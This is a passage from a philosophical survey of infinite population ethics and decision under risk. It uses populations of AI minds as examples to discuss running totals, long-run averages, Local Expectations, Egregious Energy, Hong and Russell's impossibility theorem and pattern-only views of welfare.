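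The problem also arises when people are mortal. In Cain's other example, a population triples every month, and everyone has a headache for their first month and then lives eighty years without one. A month with a headache is worth −1 and a month without one is worth 1, so each life is worth 80 × 12 − 1 = 959.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals in their first month | 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
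| Older individuals | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Total welfare that month | −1 | −1 | −3 | −9 |

If operators kept copying an AI population and each new copy went through an unpleasant month of training, every life could be very good even though total welfare in every month was negative. Adding up welfare by month, we would judge this population worse than one whose members had a pleasant first month followed by eighty years of headaches.

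As a compromise, Cain suggests following the individuals' interests whenever one option is better for each of them, and considering running totals over time only in other cases. Wilkinson warns that combining Pareto for persons with Pareto for positions in this way can bring back the incomparability in the firing-line example. He would rather accept some counterintuitive verdicts than so much incomparability. But incomparability seems easier to accept than a rule that can require eternal suffering for everyone because, at each moment, most people's suffering has not yet begun.

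Relativity causes further trouble, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Cain describes a sequence of good events worth 1 each and a sequence of bad events, the first worth −1/2 and the rest −1 each. For one observer, the first good event coincides with the first bad one, the second with the second, and so on, so the running total stays at 1/2. For another, the first bad event comes alone and each later one coincides with a good event, so the total stays at −1/2. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson treats relativity and infinite totals as similarly serious problems.

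### Long-run averages

Another approach is to divide the running total of welfare by the number of individuals counted so far and see what value this average approaches. In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, Pivato (2023) defends a version that averages welfare over everyone in an expanding region of space and time.

The sparse future has a long-run average welfare of 1/4, and the dense future has one of 1/2. When everyone's welfare lies within fixed limits, any average that exists is finite, so we can multiply it by a probability. An even chance of the two futures is worth 3/8.

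Some kinds of reindexing also leave the average unchanged. Pivato describes one kind, in which the share of the first *N* individuals who move beyond place *N* shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Swapping neighbors is an example, which is why the odd and even futures have the same average. If welfare is bounded, moving every guest in Hilbert's hotel up one room also makes no difference, because one extra place is a vanishing share of the list. But sending each guest from room *n* to room 2*n* lowers the average from 1 to 1/2 if all the old guests have a welfare of 1 and the newcomers have 0. Order also still matters in Lauwers and Vallentyne's example, where the average is 1/3 in one order and −1/3 in the other.

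Pivato's version averages over whole lives, so it gives the right answer in the headache example, where every life is worth 959. It does not cover the immortal people in the sphere example, because he assumes that each life fits within some finite region. He also assumes that the population of a region grows more slowly than exponentially as the region expands, an assumption that could fail for AI minds that keep making copies of themselves.

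Some populations have no long-run average. Suppose one neutral mind is followed by one happy mind (welfare 1) and one unhappy mind (welfare −1), then two of each, then four of each, and so on. Pivato points out that the running average keeps rising above 1/3 and then returning to zero. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, studies ways to extend the ranking to such cases, but different sets of principles allow different extensions.

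A more serious problem is that changing finitely many lives never changes the average, so even saving a trillion minds adds nothing. Nakamura accepts this and weakens Pareto to require that an outcome rank as better only when everyone gains at least some fixed amount. A laboratory that can help only finitely many minds would then face infinitarian paralysis again. We could break ties between equal averages by adding up finite gains and losses. But this would bring back fanaticism, because any chance of raising the average, however small, would outweigh saving any finite number of minds.

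## Expected value worked out mind by mind

Running totals and long-run averages put a value on each outcome before we apply any probabilities. We can instead start by working out each mind's expected welfare, which is a finite number even when there are infinitely many minds, and then use these numbers to compare whole populations.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose a laboratory could bring about any of three futures for the same infinite list of AI minds. In the high future, every mind has welfare 2. In the alternating future, odd-numbered minds have welfare 1 and even-numbered minds have 0. In the zero future, every mind has 0. Additivity, which compares two futures by adding up the differences in each mind's welfare, ranks the high future first and the zero future last.

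Suppose the laboratory must choose between the alternating future for certain and an even chance of the high or zero future. As with Bostrom's three worlds, a ranking alone does not settle the choice. Additivity can't measure the gaps between the futures either, because the differences add up to infinity in both cases.

A ranking of outcomes is enough to settle some choices between gambles. A 60% chance of the high future and a 40% chance of the zero future is clearly better than an even chance of each. This judgment follows from Stochastic Dominance, the principle that a gamble is at least as good as another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to lead to that outcome or something better. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that this principle can recover many of the plausible implications of expected-value reasoning. It adds that infinite worlds may be easier to evaluate if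 we don't need to measure the gaps between outcomes.

However, Stochastic Dominance does not rank the laboratory's options when applied to these three futures alone, because the gamble is more likely to produce the high future but less likely to produce a future at least as good as the alternating one.

### The expected world

Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, uses the name Local Expectations for a method that Bostrom, Meacham and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed separately, with some differences in detail. We calculate each individual's expected welfare under a gamble and treat the results as an imaginary outcome, which Wilkinson calls the expected world. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected world is at least as good as the other's.

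| Mind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, if the coin lands heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | … |
| Gamble, if the coin lands tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Expected world of the gamble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Alternating future for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

For every mind, the expected world of the gamble is at least as good as the alternating future, and it is better for the even-numbered minds, so the laboratory should gamble. The expected world only summarizes each mind's chances, and no mind will end up with a welfare of 1 if the laboratory gambles.

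If we compare expected worlds by Additivity, gamble *A* is at least as good as gamble *B* when

Σᵢ (E_A[*X*ᵢ] − E_B[*X*ᵢ]) ≥ 0

where E_A[*X*ᵢ] is the expected welfare of individual *i* under *A*. As before, the sum must be the same in whatever order we add.

Calculating expected welfare for each individual makes it possible again to weigh probability against welfare, which infinite totals had prevented. In an example of Meacham's, infinitely many individuals can each have a welfare of 2 for certain, or all face a one-third chance of 3 and a two-thirds chance of 1. The gamble is worse because it gives each of them an expected welfare of only 5/3. If the chance of 3 were one half, the options would be equally good. As with Ord's infinite totals, a small chance of a good outcome is no longer as good as a guarantee of it.

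Arntzenius and Meacham disagree about how to compare the expected worlds. Meacham requires the sum of differences to have the same sign in every order, while Arntzenius adds up expected welfare within growing regions of space and time. Suppose minds are evenly spaced along an endless line and numbered …, −1, 0, 1, …. One policy gives 9 units of welfare to every mind with a positive number and 0 to the rest, and another gives 1 to every mind. Meacham's theory permits either policy. Arntzenius's theory favors the unequal one, but would favor the equal one if the positive-numbered minds got only 1.1. Meacham admits that these verdicts are appealing, but they depend on where the minds are.

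### Keeping the labels fixed

Local Expectations adds up what happens to the same mind in different states, so we need to know which mind is which in every state. For example, we might choose between two plans before tossing a fair coin. The steady plan makes the odd-numbered minds happy however the coin lands. The switching plan makes the odd-numbered minds happy on heads and the even-numbered ones happy on tails.

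| Mind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan, heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Steady plan, tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Steady plan, expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Switching plan, heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Switching plan, tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Switching plan, expected | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | … |

Under Isomorphism, the plans turn out equally well however the coin lands, because swapping neighbors on tails turns one plan's outcome into the other's. But in the switching plan's expected world, infinitely many minds have half a unit less than in the steady plan's, and infinitely many have half a unit more, so Additivity does not rank the two.

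Keeping both methods and treating the two expected worlds as equally good has an implausible consequence. Consider a third plan with four equally likely states, each with a different quarter of the list happy: minds 1, 5, 9 and so on in the first, minds 2, 6, 10 and so on in the second, and likewise for the other two. Every state has infinitely many happy minds and infinitely many unhappy ones, so under Isomorphism this plan also turns out exactly as well as the steady plan. But its expected world gives every mind ¼. If plans that turn out equally well in every state are equally good, and we rank plans by their expected worlds, then ¼ for everybody is as good as ½ for everybody.

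So anyone who uses Local Expectations can't relabel the minds in one state but not in another. Relabeling them the same way in every state and under every option is harmless, because it only changes the order in which the expected welfares appear, and Additivity doesn't depend on order.

The labels also have to stay fixed between options. In another of Meacham's examples, the odd-numbered individuals have 2 and the even-numbered ones have −1, and a theft would take one unit from each. If we compare each individual with themselves, the losses are 1, 1, 1, 1, …, and the theft is clearly wrong. The differences become 4, −2, 4, −2, … if we compare each individual with their neighbor instead, and we can no longer conclude that the theft is wrong. Meacham therefore requires a consistent one-to-one pairing that stays as close as possible to our ordinary judgments about who is who.

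### Egregious Energy

Even with fixed labels, Local Expectations can recommend a gamble that is certain to make things worse. Wilkinson shows this with a case called Egregious Energy.

Suppose humanity has discovered an energy source that would improve many lives for a limited time. It may take a while to get working, but the longer it takes, the longer the benefits will last. It also causes pollution that will harm everyone who lives afterward, by smaller and smaller amounts. The future is infinitely long, and the same people will exist whatever humanity decides.

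We can list people in the order they live and divide them into batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The source starts working in batch *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ. The table gives the change in welfare for each person in a batch, compared with leaving the source alone.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Starts in batch 1 (probability 1/2) | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
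| Starts in batch 2 (probability 1/4) | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| Starts in batch 3 (probability 1/8) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| Starts in batch 4 (probability 1/16) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| Expected change per person | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

No matter when the source starts, only one batch benefits, so the total gain is finite. Each later batch loses one unit in total, since 2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4 and 8 × 1/8 all equal 1. There are infinitely many later batches, so the total loss is infinite. By Additivity, every possible result of using the source is worse than not using it.

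But everyone's expected welfare goes up. A person in batch 3, for example, has a 1/8 chance of gaining 2 and a 3/4 chance of losing 1/4, an expected gain of 1/4 − 3/16 = 1/16. Local Expectations therefore recommends the energy source. The expected gains sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the method counts a guaranteed infinite loss as a gain of two units.

With probability 1/2ⁿ, the source starts in batch *n*, and the people in that batch gain 2ⁿ units between them. The expected total gain is therefore infinite, as in the doubling system. The expected total loss is also infinite, so the result depends on the order in which we add. Adding up each outcome first always gives a net loss, while adding up each person's prospects first always gives a net gain.

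Meacham could reply that his theory covers only gambles with finitely many states, and Egregious Energy has infinitely many. With finitely many states, finite gains in each state would mean a finite expected gain, and the infinite losses would still outweigh it. But this restriction is hard to accept for futures without an upper limit. If an AI project could start working in any year, however late, there are already infinitely many states.

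Wilkinson thinks we should give up Local Expectations and keep Guaranteed Betterness, the principle that a gamble is better if each of its possible outcomes is better than every possible outcome of the alternative. This is a weak form of Statewise Dominance. One argument for Guaranteed Betterness is that a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about. If we care about how good the outcome is overall, a theory fails to do this when following it is certain to make the outcome worse.

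Another argument replaces outcomes with equally good ones. If the source starts in batch 1, then among the first seven people, one gains 2, two lose 1/2 each and four lose 1/4 each, which adds up to zero. By Additivity, the outcome would be equally good if those seven people's welfare did not change at all. In each other outcome, we can likewise cancel the gain against enough of the later losses. Nobody gains in any of the new outcomes, so everyone's expected change is zero or negative. Local Expectations now implies that we should reject the energy source, the reverse of what it implied before, although each new outcome is exactly as good as the one it replaced and has the same probability.

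A defender could answer that the replacement changed each person's prospects, and that prospects are what matter. Everyone in the original case would, for their own sake, want humanity to use the source. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it harder to accept worsening every individual's prospects than to reject Guaranteed Betterness. A general theorem shows that the conflict extends well beyond this case. But expected-value reasoning is meant to rank gambles by how good their outcomes are and how likely each is. Local Expectations gives different answers even when neither has changed, so it is not a faithful extension of that reasoning.

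### Expectations of differences

Wilkinson's alternative adds up welfare within each outcome before bringing in probabilities. We choose one possible outcome as a baseline and, for each outcome, add up how much every individual's welfare differs from the baseline. We then multiply each total by the probability of its outcome and add the results, as in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

In a simple case, a laboratory can leave every mind at 1 or take a gamble that affects only the first three:

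| Possible outcome | Mind 1 | Mind 2 | Mind 3 | Every other mind | Total difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble succeeds (probability 1/2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gamble fails (baseline, probability 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No gamble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The gamble has an expected difference of 2½, compared with 2 for the certain option, so the gamble is better. For Egregious Energy, we can use leaving the source alone as the baseline, with a value of 0. Every possible result of using the source has a value of minus infinity, so the expected value of using it is also minus infinity, and humanity should leave it alone.

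Wilkinson proves that this method follows from three principles, for any transitive ranking of gambles. One is Stochastic Dominance. The others are:

- **Finite Expectations:** if two gambles have finite expected totals of welfare, the one with the higher expected total is better, and equal totals are equally good.
- **Separability of Value:** this is Lauwers and Vallentyne's Zero Independence extended to gambles, with the same additions made to every outcome of both.

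Finite Expectations builds in neutrality about risk, so someone who thinks we should play it safe with finite populations would reject it.

The method fails if the differences from the baseline are infinite for both options. Suppose the laboratory can choose between the alternating future for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 3 for everybody and 0 for everybody. If the zero future is the baseline, both options have an infinite expected difference. If the alternating future is the baseline, the gamble's value is half of infinity minus half of infinity, which is undefined.

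Wilkinson therefore proposes a stronger version that compares the sizes of the steps between outcomes. The lower step, from the zero future to the alternating future, adds 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The upper step, from the alternating future to the future with 3 for everybody, adds 2, 3, 2, 3, …. The upper step is more than twice as large, because doubling the lower step gives only 2, 0, 2, 0, …. If we count the lower step as 1, the upper step is worth at least 2. Compared with the certain option, the gamble has a half chance of gaining the upper step and a half chance of losing the lower one, so it is better by at least ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½, even without an exact value for the upper step.

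The stronger version follows from Stochastic Dominance, Separability of Value and two further principles. Under Independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change their ranking. Under Extrapolated Expectations, a probability *p* of an improvement on the zero future is as good as getting *p* times that improvement for certain. Local Expectations implies Extrapolated Expectations, so rejecting the latter would not help a defender of Local Expectations.

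### A gamble at 49 percent

Even this version leaves many gambles unranked. In the earlier choice between the alternating future for certain and a gamble between 2 for everybody and 0 for everybody, the lower step is again 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the upper step is now 1, 2, 1, 2, …. At even odds the gamble is better, because the upper step is larger than the lower one.

Suppose the chance of success falls to 49%. The upper step must now be worth at least 51/49, or about 1.04, times as much as the lower one. But 1.04 times the lower step is 1.04, 0, 1.04, 0, …. This is larger than the upper step for every odd-numbered mind and smaller for every even-numbered one. Additivity therefore can't compare the two steps, and the gamble, which was clearly better at 50%, is now impossible to rank.

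Wilkinson points out that Local Expectations does no better. At a 49% chance of success, its expected world gives everybody 0.98, which is worse than 1 for the odd-numbered minds and better than 0 for the rest. Wilkinson blames Additivity, and notes that we can combine expectations of differences with almost any stronger ranking of outcomes. For example, if we add up the minds in numerical order, the upper step is about three times as large as the lower one. The gamble is then better whenever its chance of success is above 25%, though that threshold depends on the order.

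Expectations of differences also can't compare the switching plan with the steady plan under Additivity, because on tails infinitely many minds gain and infinitely many lose. The method also requires the same individuals to exist in every outcome, which is a severe restriction when choosing how many AI minds to create.

### When we can ignore the rest of the universe

Longtermism is roughly the view that the value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. The simplest argument for it relies on ranking acts by expected total welfare, with everyone's welfare weighted equally. Tarsney and Wilkinson ask whether this argument still works if the universe is infinite.

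Both Local Expectations and expectations of differences support a cautious principle. For each individual and each level of welfare, we take the difference our choice makes to the probability that the individual has that level. We multiply this difference by the level, then add up the products for all individuals and levels. The principle gives a verdict only if the total doesn't depend on the order of addition, so it gives none on Egregious Energy.

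Working out expected value mind by mind lets us ignore anyone whose chances stay the same. Suppose a distant infinite population will be happy on only one result of a fair coin toss, and our choice determines whether that result is heads or tails. Every distant mind has a one-half chance of happiness under either option, so these minds drop out of the calculation, even though the choice may decide what happens to all of them. If three nearby minds have a combined expected welfare of 3 under one option and 2 under the other, the first option is better.

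The principle also helps with one of the more plausible ways our acts could have infinite effects. Our acts might influence which individuals form by accident in the endless time after ordinary life has ended, since even slight changes in gravity can alter the random fluctuations that produce them. But we have no idea how, so each possible mind is equally likely to appear whatever we do. We can therefore ignore everything except the finite part of the universe that we predictably affect.

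We can't do this if we predictably affect infinitely many individuals. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that complete infinitely many operations in a finite time. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider these possibilities speculative, but give them nonzero probability. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive this century also makes it more likely that someone will eventually use such technology. The choices longtermists care about most therefore affect these probabilities, though everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast may not.

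They mention that evidential decision theory offers another way to affect infinitely many individuals. On this theory, we should count what our choices are evidence for as well as what they cause. In an infinite universe with infinitely many people in situations like ours, our choices are evidence about theirs. This could be especially clear for an AI mind with infinitely many exact copies, since they would all run the same program on the same inputs.

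Infinite predictable effects are not always a problem. The table lists four kinds of choice, all based on Tarsney and Wilkinson's examples. When a population might not exist, Tarsney and Wilkinson count nonexistence as zero welfare.

| Effect of the choice | Change in expected welfare, mind by mind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of infinitely many minds with a welfare of 1 from 50% to 51% | +0.01, +0.01, … | Better |
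| Raises the chance of 2 for everybody from 5% to 5.1%, and lowers the chance of 1 for everybody by as much | +0.001, +0.001, … | Better |
| Raises the chance of a population with welfare 1, −1, 1, −1, … from 50% to 51% | +0.01, −0.01, … | None |
| Raises the chance of welfare 2, 6, 2, 6, … from 50% to 51%, with 3, 4, 3, 4, … as the alternative | −0.01, +0.02, … | None |

The principle needs a small correction to handle the choice in the second row. For each mind, the added chance of 2 and the lost chance of 1 count as separate terms, so infinitely many positive terms have to be weighed against infinitely many negative ones. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring welfare from a baseline outcome in which everybody has 1, which leaves only the positive terms.

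When the principle can evaluate an infinite effect, that effect outweighs every finite one, however small the probability of the infinite effect. Since almost all such effects lie in the far future, they strengthen the case for longtermism. The case is threatened if our options are instead incomparable, which seems likely for an endless future of AI minds. To get the clear result in the first row, we would have to be confident that the misery in that future adds up to a finite amount. If even one mind in a billion had a bad life, there would be infinitely many bad lives, and the principle would not determine whether making that future more likely was an improvement.

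Tarsney and Wilkinson think widespread incomparability would be a good reason to reject adding up value in a risk-neutral way, and they consider several replacements. We could give less weight to welfare in the distant future, care mainly about ourselves and those close to us, or count only individuals who will exist whatever we do. We could also ignore very small probabilities, which might remove universe-building and infinite computers from the calculation. They think each replacement has worse drawbacks than the theories it would replace, and they hope a better extension of risk-neutral reasoning will leave fewer options incomparable. Until someone finds one, they write, worries about infinity "cannot be totally allayed".

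In an earlier version of the same work, Tarsney and Wilkinson suggested that the greatest challenge might come from effects that are finite in every outcome but have no upper limit, as in the doubling system. Knowing that we can affect only finitely many individuals does not help if the expected number affected is infinite. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence about the future plausibly supports probabilities for which expected value breaks down, and that several proposed extensions of expected-value theory can't handle them. According to Wilkinson, a strong enough extension can, so impartial and risk-neutral theories may still be viable.

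## When a gamble is better for everyone but certain to turn out worse

In Egregious Energy, using the new energy source improved everyone's prospects but was certain to make the outcome worse. That case assumed that welfare adds up across people and that everyone weighs risks by expected value. Hong and Russell show that giving up either assumption is rarely enough to avoid the problem. The underlying conflict is between Statewise Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a gamble is better overall if it is better for every individual, and at least as good overall if it is at least as good for every individual.

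### The Social St Petersburg Paradox

Hong and Russell imagine that Hilbert has opened a hotel in St Petersburg and has two plans for making his guests happy. Under the risky plan, he flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *k* flips, every guest gets 2ᵏ units of happiness. Under the safe plan, guest *n* gets 2ⁿ units for sure.

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
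| Every guest, risky plan | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Guest 1, safe plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | … |
| Guest 2, safe plan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | … |
| Guest 3, safe plan | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | … |
| Guest 4, safe plan | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | … |

Under one plan, guest 3 gets 8 units for sure. Under the risky plan, guest 3 plays a game whose expected payoff is infinite, like that of the doubling system. If guests should go by expected happiness, the risky plan is better for guest 3 and for every other guest. Ex Ante Pareto then implies that the risky plan is better overall.

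If the first heads comes on flip 3, everybody gets 8 units under the risky plan. Under the safe plan, guest 1 gets 6 fewer, guest 2 gets 4 fewer, guest 3 gets the same, and every later guest gets at least 8 more. The losses total 10 and the gains are infinite, so the safe plan has turned out better by Additivity. The same is true no matter when the first heads comes, because only finitely many guests can do worse under the safe plan. The safe plan is therefore better by Statewise Dominance.

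The weak point is the preferences the guests are supposed to have. Guest 40 would have to give up 2⁴⁰ units for a game with less than one chance in a trillion of yielding more. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) argues that something is wrong with people who have such preferences, since they cannot give the game any value that an actual outcome could have. One could also deny that anyone's happiness can grow without limit.

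### Two Teams

Hong and Russell's second case needs neither unlimited happiness nor guests who chase tiny chances. The guests form two infinite teams, Red and Blue. Each team consists of cohorts, with 2 people in the first cohort, 16 in the second, 512 in the third, and 2 to the power *n*² in the *n*th. The only prize is a cake, and Hilbert can choose between two games:

- **One Team Wins:** Hilbert flips a coin to choose a team, then flips another until it lands heads. If this takes *n* flips, everyone in cohort *n* of the chosen team gets a cake.
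- **Both Teams Can Win:** Hilbert doesn't choose a team. If the first flip is heads, nobody gets anything. If the first heads comes on flip *n* + 1, everyone in cohort *n* of both teams gets a cake.

Someone in cohort 2 wins the first game if Hilbert chooses their team and the first heads comes on flip 2, which has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. They win the second game if the first heads comes on flip 3, which also has probability 1/8. In general, everyone in cohort *n* has a chance of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ in either game. The games are therefore equally good for each person, and by Ex Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. But the numbers of winners are very different:

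| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Winners, One Team Wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 | … |
| Winners, Both Teams Can Win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | … |

One Team Wins produces more winners in every state, so it is better by Statewise Dominance. Capping the value of an outcome would not remove the conflict, as long as an extra winner always adds some value.

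The case works only if there is no limit on the number of flips. If the flipping had to stop after ten, cohort 10 could win in One Team Wins but not in Both Teams Can Win, and the games would no longer be equally good for everyone. Goodman and Lederman avoid the conflict by considering only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Someone who thinks the number of future AI minds has no upper limit can't adopt this restriction.

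### Finite populations

In any state of Two Teams, only finitely many people win. The others could be people who never exist, so the problem can arise even if the population is certain to be finite. *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) proves a result of this kind about Anteriority. Under this principle, two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing under both and, if they exist, the same chances of each level of welfare.

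Goodsell's example involves people on Jupiter and Saturn, but we can use AI minds in two laboratories that never interact. Someone will flip a coin until it lands tails, count the flips, and then press a red or a blue button at random. The other laboratory has set up its machines to create 2ⁿ happy minds if the blue button is pressed after *n* flips. Our laboratory must choose which button to link its machines to, and they will create 2ⁿ different happy minds if that button is pressed.

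If we choose blue, there is a 50% chance that neither laboratory creates minds and a 50% chance that both do. If we choose red, exactly one laboratory creates minds.

| Total number of minds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if we choose red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Probability if we choose blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

Red has a one-half chance of two happy minds where blue has a one-half chance of none, and the buttons are otherwise the same. Red is therefore better by Stochastic Dominance. Yet every possible mind has the same chance of existing whichever button we choose, so Anteriority implies that the options are equally good.

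Goodsell gives up Anteriority and accepts the strange consequence that the right choice for our laboratory depends on which button the other laboratory chose. Derek Parfit objected to judging populations by average welfare, arguing that research into ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Goodsell points out that this objection is no longer decisive, because for anyone who accepts dominance, a similar coin-flipping arrangement in ancient Egypt could be relevant to that choice.

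We could restrict Anteriority to cases with finitely many possible people. Goodsell reports, without proof, that this version is consistent with the other principles in the argument. But a conflict returns with only two people, Ann and Bob, if we rank finite outcomes by total welfare and an individual's welfare has no upper limit. The example works like the earlier one in which a single laboratory used an extra coin toss to set the number of minds at its two sites. Ann and Bob each face the same chances under both gambles, but one gamble offers better chances of a high total.

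### Four principles that cannot all be true

Hong and Russell's theorem replaces the assumptions about cakes and head counts with two much weaker ones. Each individual has a baseline, which we can think of as a fairly good life, and benefits are improvements on it.

- **Interpersonal Compensation:** whatever benefits a finite group could receive, there are some benefits to a finite group of other people that would be better overall.
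- **Stochastic Compensation:** whatever benefit a person could receive in one event, there is some benefit that would be at least as good for that person if they received it in another event that is at least as probable.

No transitive ranking of gambles satisfies both of these principles along with Ex Ante Pareto and Statewise Dominance. The proof of this theorem builds a general version of Two Teams. Interpersonal Compensation lets us find benefits for each new cohort that outweigh everything the previous pair would get. Stochastic Compensation then lets us move each cohort's benefits one flip later without making the gamble worse for anyone in that cohort. The result is one gamble that is better in every state and another that is at least as good for everyone.

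The proof doesn't require us to add up welfare or even to measure it in numbers. Interpersonal Compensation also allows for considerable concern for the individual. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described an electrician who suffers terrible shocks so that a vast audience can keep watching a broadcast. Someone who thinks no audience is large enough to justify this can still accept the principle, which requires only that some benefits to others, perhaps much greater ones, could outweigh what the electrician would gain if the broadcast stopped.

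### What each way out costs

Local Expectations gives up **Statewise Dominance**, so it can prefer a gamble that we know will turn out worse, as in Egregious Energy. Hong and Russell agree with Wilkinson that this is too much to accept, and add that such a theory "seems to be just changing the subject".

Giving up **Stochastic Compensation** means that a larger chance of a prize can be worse for you than a smaller chance of the same prize. Most forms of risk aversion do not go this far, so the theorem still applies to them. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero causes problems even in finite cases. Suppose we ignore one-in-a-million chances, and a million people each hold a ticket in a lottery for one cake. By Ex Ante Pareto, the lottery is no better than giving out nothing, although somebody is certain to get a cake.

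To escape, we have to ignore some states as strange or remote, such as those where the coin lands tails ten times in a row. Take someone in cohort 10, who has a 1/2,048 chance of winning a cake in One Team Wins and can win only if the first heads comes on flip 10. Suppose a second game gives everyone a hundred cakes if the first ten flips are all tails, which has a 1/1,024 chance of happening. The second game offers this person twice the chance of a hundred times as much cake, but we would have to call it worse for them because they win only in states we ignore.

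If swapping two people's welfare makes no difference to how good an outcome is, we can compensate for one person's loss by giving the same benefit to somebody else, and a little more to a third person. Rejecting Interpersonal Compensation therefore means giving up this kind of impartiality. One option is to give people unequal weights, which Hong and Russell consider wildly unfair. The other is to treat everyone alike but leave most outcomes unranked. They show that such a view must set some limit, say six people, so that if six people each lose a cake, no number of gains to others can make up for it. It is hard to think of a reason for choosing six, and any such limit means that nearly everything we do is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

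One can give up **Ex Ante Pareto** and still hold that an outcome is better if everyone in it is better off. The drawback is that a gamble can then be worse overall even though everyone faces a smaller risk. Wilkinson's expectations of differences take this approach, since they depend on what happens to individuals in each outcome but not on the risks each individual faces. Hong and Russell note that Wilkinson does not prove his principles consistent.

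Suppose Hilbert gives out electric shocks instead of cakes. Under one plan, he shocks cohort *n* of a randomly chosen team if the first heads comes on flip *n*. Under the other, he shocks cohort *n* of both teams if it comes on flip *n* + 1 or *n* + 2. The second plan makes everyone's risk one and a half times as large, but it shocks fewer people in every state:

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
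|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocked under the first plan | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 | … |
| Shocked under the second plan | 0 | 4 | 36 | 1,056 | … |

If we knew only these totals, we would choose the second plan without hesitation. It seems wrong only when we think about what each person would choose for themselves.

### The case for looking only at patterns

Rejecting Ex Ante Pareto is easiest for someone who already thinks that only the pattern of welfare matters. On this view, which Isomorphism expresses for outcomes, good and bad experiences matter, but not whose they are. A person's chances depend on what happens to that same person in different states. If it doesn't matter who has which experiences within a state, it is hard to see why it should matter across states. Someone who holds this view therefore has a reason to reject Ex Ante Pareto that doesn't depend on the paradox, and can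 keep Hong and Russell's other three principles.

This is the best argument for reindexing so far, because the same idea deals with several other problems. The soccer team is no better after everybody's talent rises by one, because its pattern is unchanged. The odd and even futures are equally good, since the proof that they were incomparable relied on Pareto. Both versions of Cain's sphere of suffering contain infinitely many good moments and infinitely many bad ones. If only moments of experience matter, the two versions are equally good and there is no conflict between people and times. In Two Teams, a pattern-only view can prefer the game with more winners.

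Hong and Russell acknowledge that rejecting Pareto principles gives a unified response to puzzles of this kind. But that response can still be wrong about individual cases, and it is hard to believe that eternal suffering for everyone is as good as eternal happiness after a finite wait.

### Better for everyone and no better overall

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, describes a case that shows what we give up. An infinite row of people is in danger, and there are two ways to help:

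| Probability | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan saves | person 1 | people 1–2 | people 1–4 | … |
| Second plan saves | person 2 | people 3–4 | people 5–8 | … |

The first plan is certain to save person 1, whom the second plan never saves. Everyone else is twice as likely to be saved under the first plan. Person 2, for example, has a 2/3 chance instead of 1/3, and person 3 has a 4/9 chance instead of 2/9. Yet both plans save the same number of people in every state, and infinitely many people die under either one. A pattern-only view implies that the plans are equally good, even though the first gives everyone a better chance of survival.

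Wilkinson's approach gives the same result here because it also counts the lives saved in each state. The views differ when there is no risk. Someone who keeps Pareto for outcomes can still say that the soccer team improves when every player does, but someone with a pattern-only view can't. Both views escape Hong and Russell's theorem, so it gives us no reason to accept the more extreme one.

Kowalczyk proposes a way to avoid choosing between the conflicting principles, by saying that "better" has no determinate meaning in such cases. We could extend the concept to them by adding up the changes in each individual's expected welfare, or by taking the expected total of the changes. Kowalczyk suggests that both extensions may fit the ordinary concept equally well, and compares them to two ways of measuring size, by one-to-one matching or by the rule that a part is smaller than the whole. The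 two measures agree about finite collections, but perhaps neither is uniquely correct for infinite ones. This diagnosis is plausible, but a laboratory choosing between the two rescue plans would still not know which to prefer.

### Putting values on patterns

A pattern-only view also must assign a value to each pattern, because isomorphism only determines which outcomes are equally good, and expected value requires a number for each outcome.

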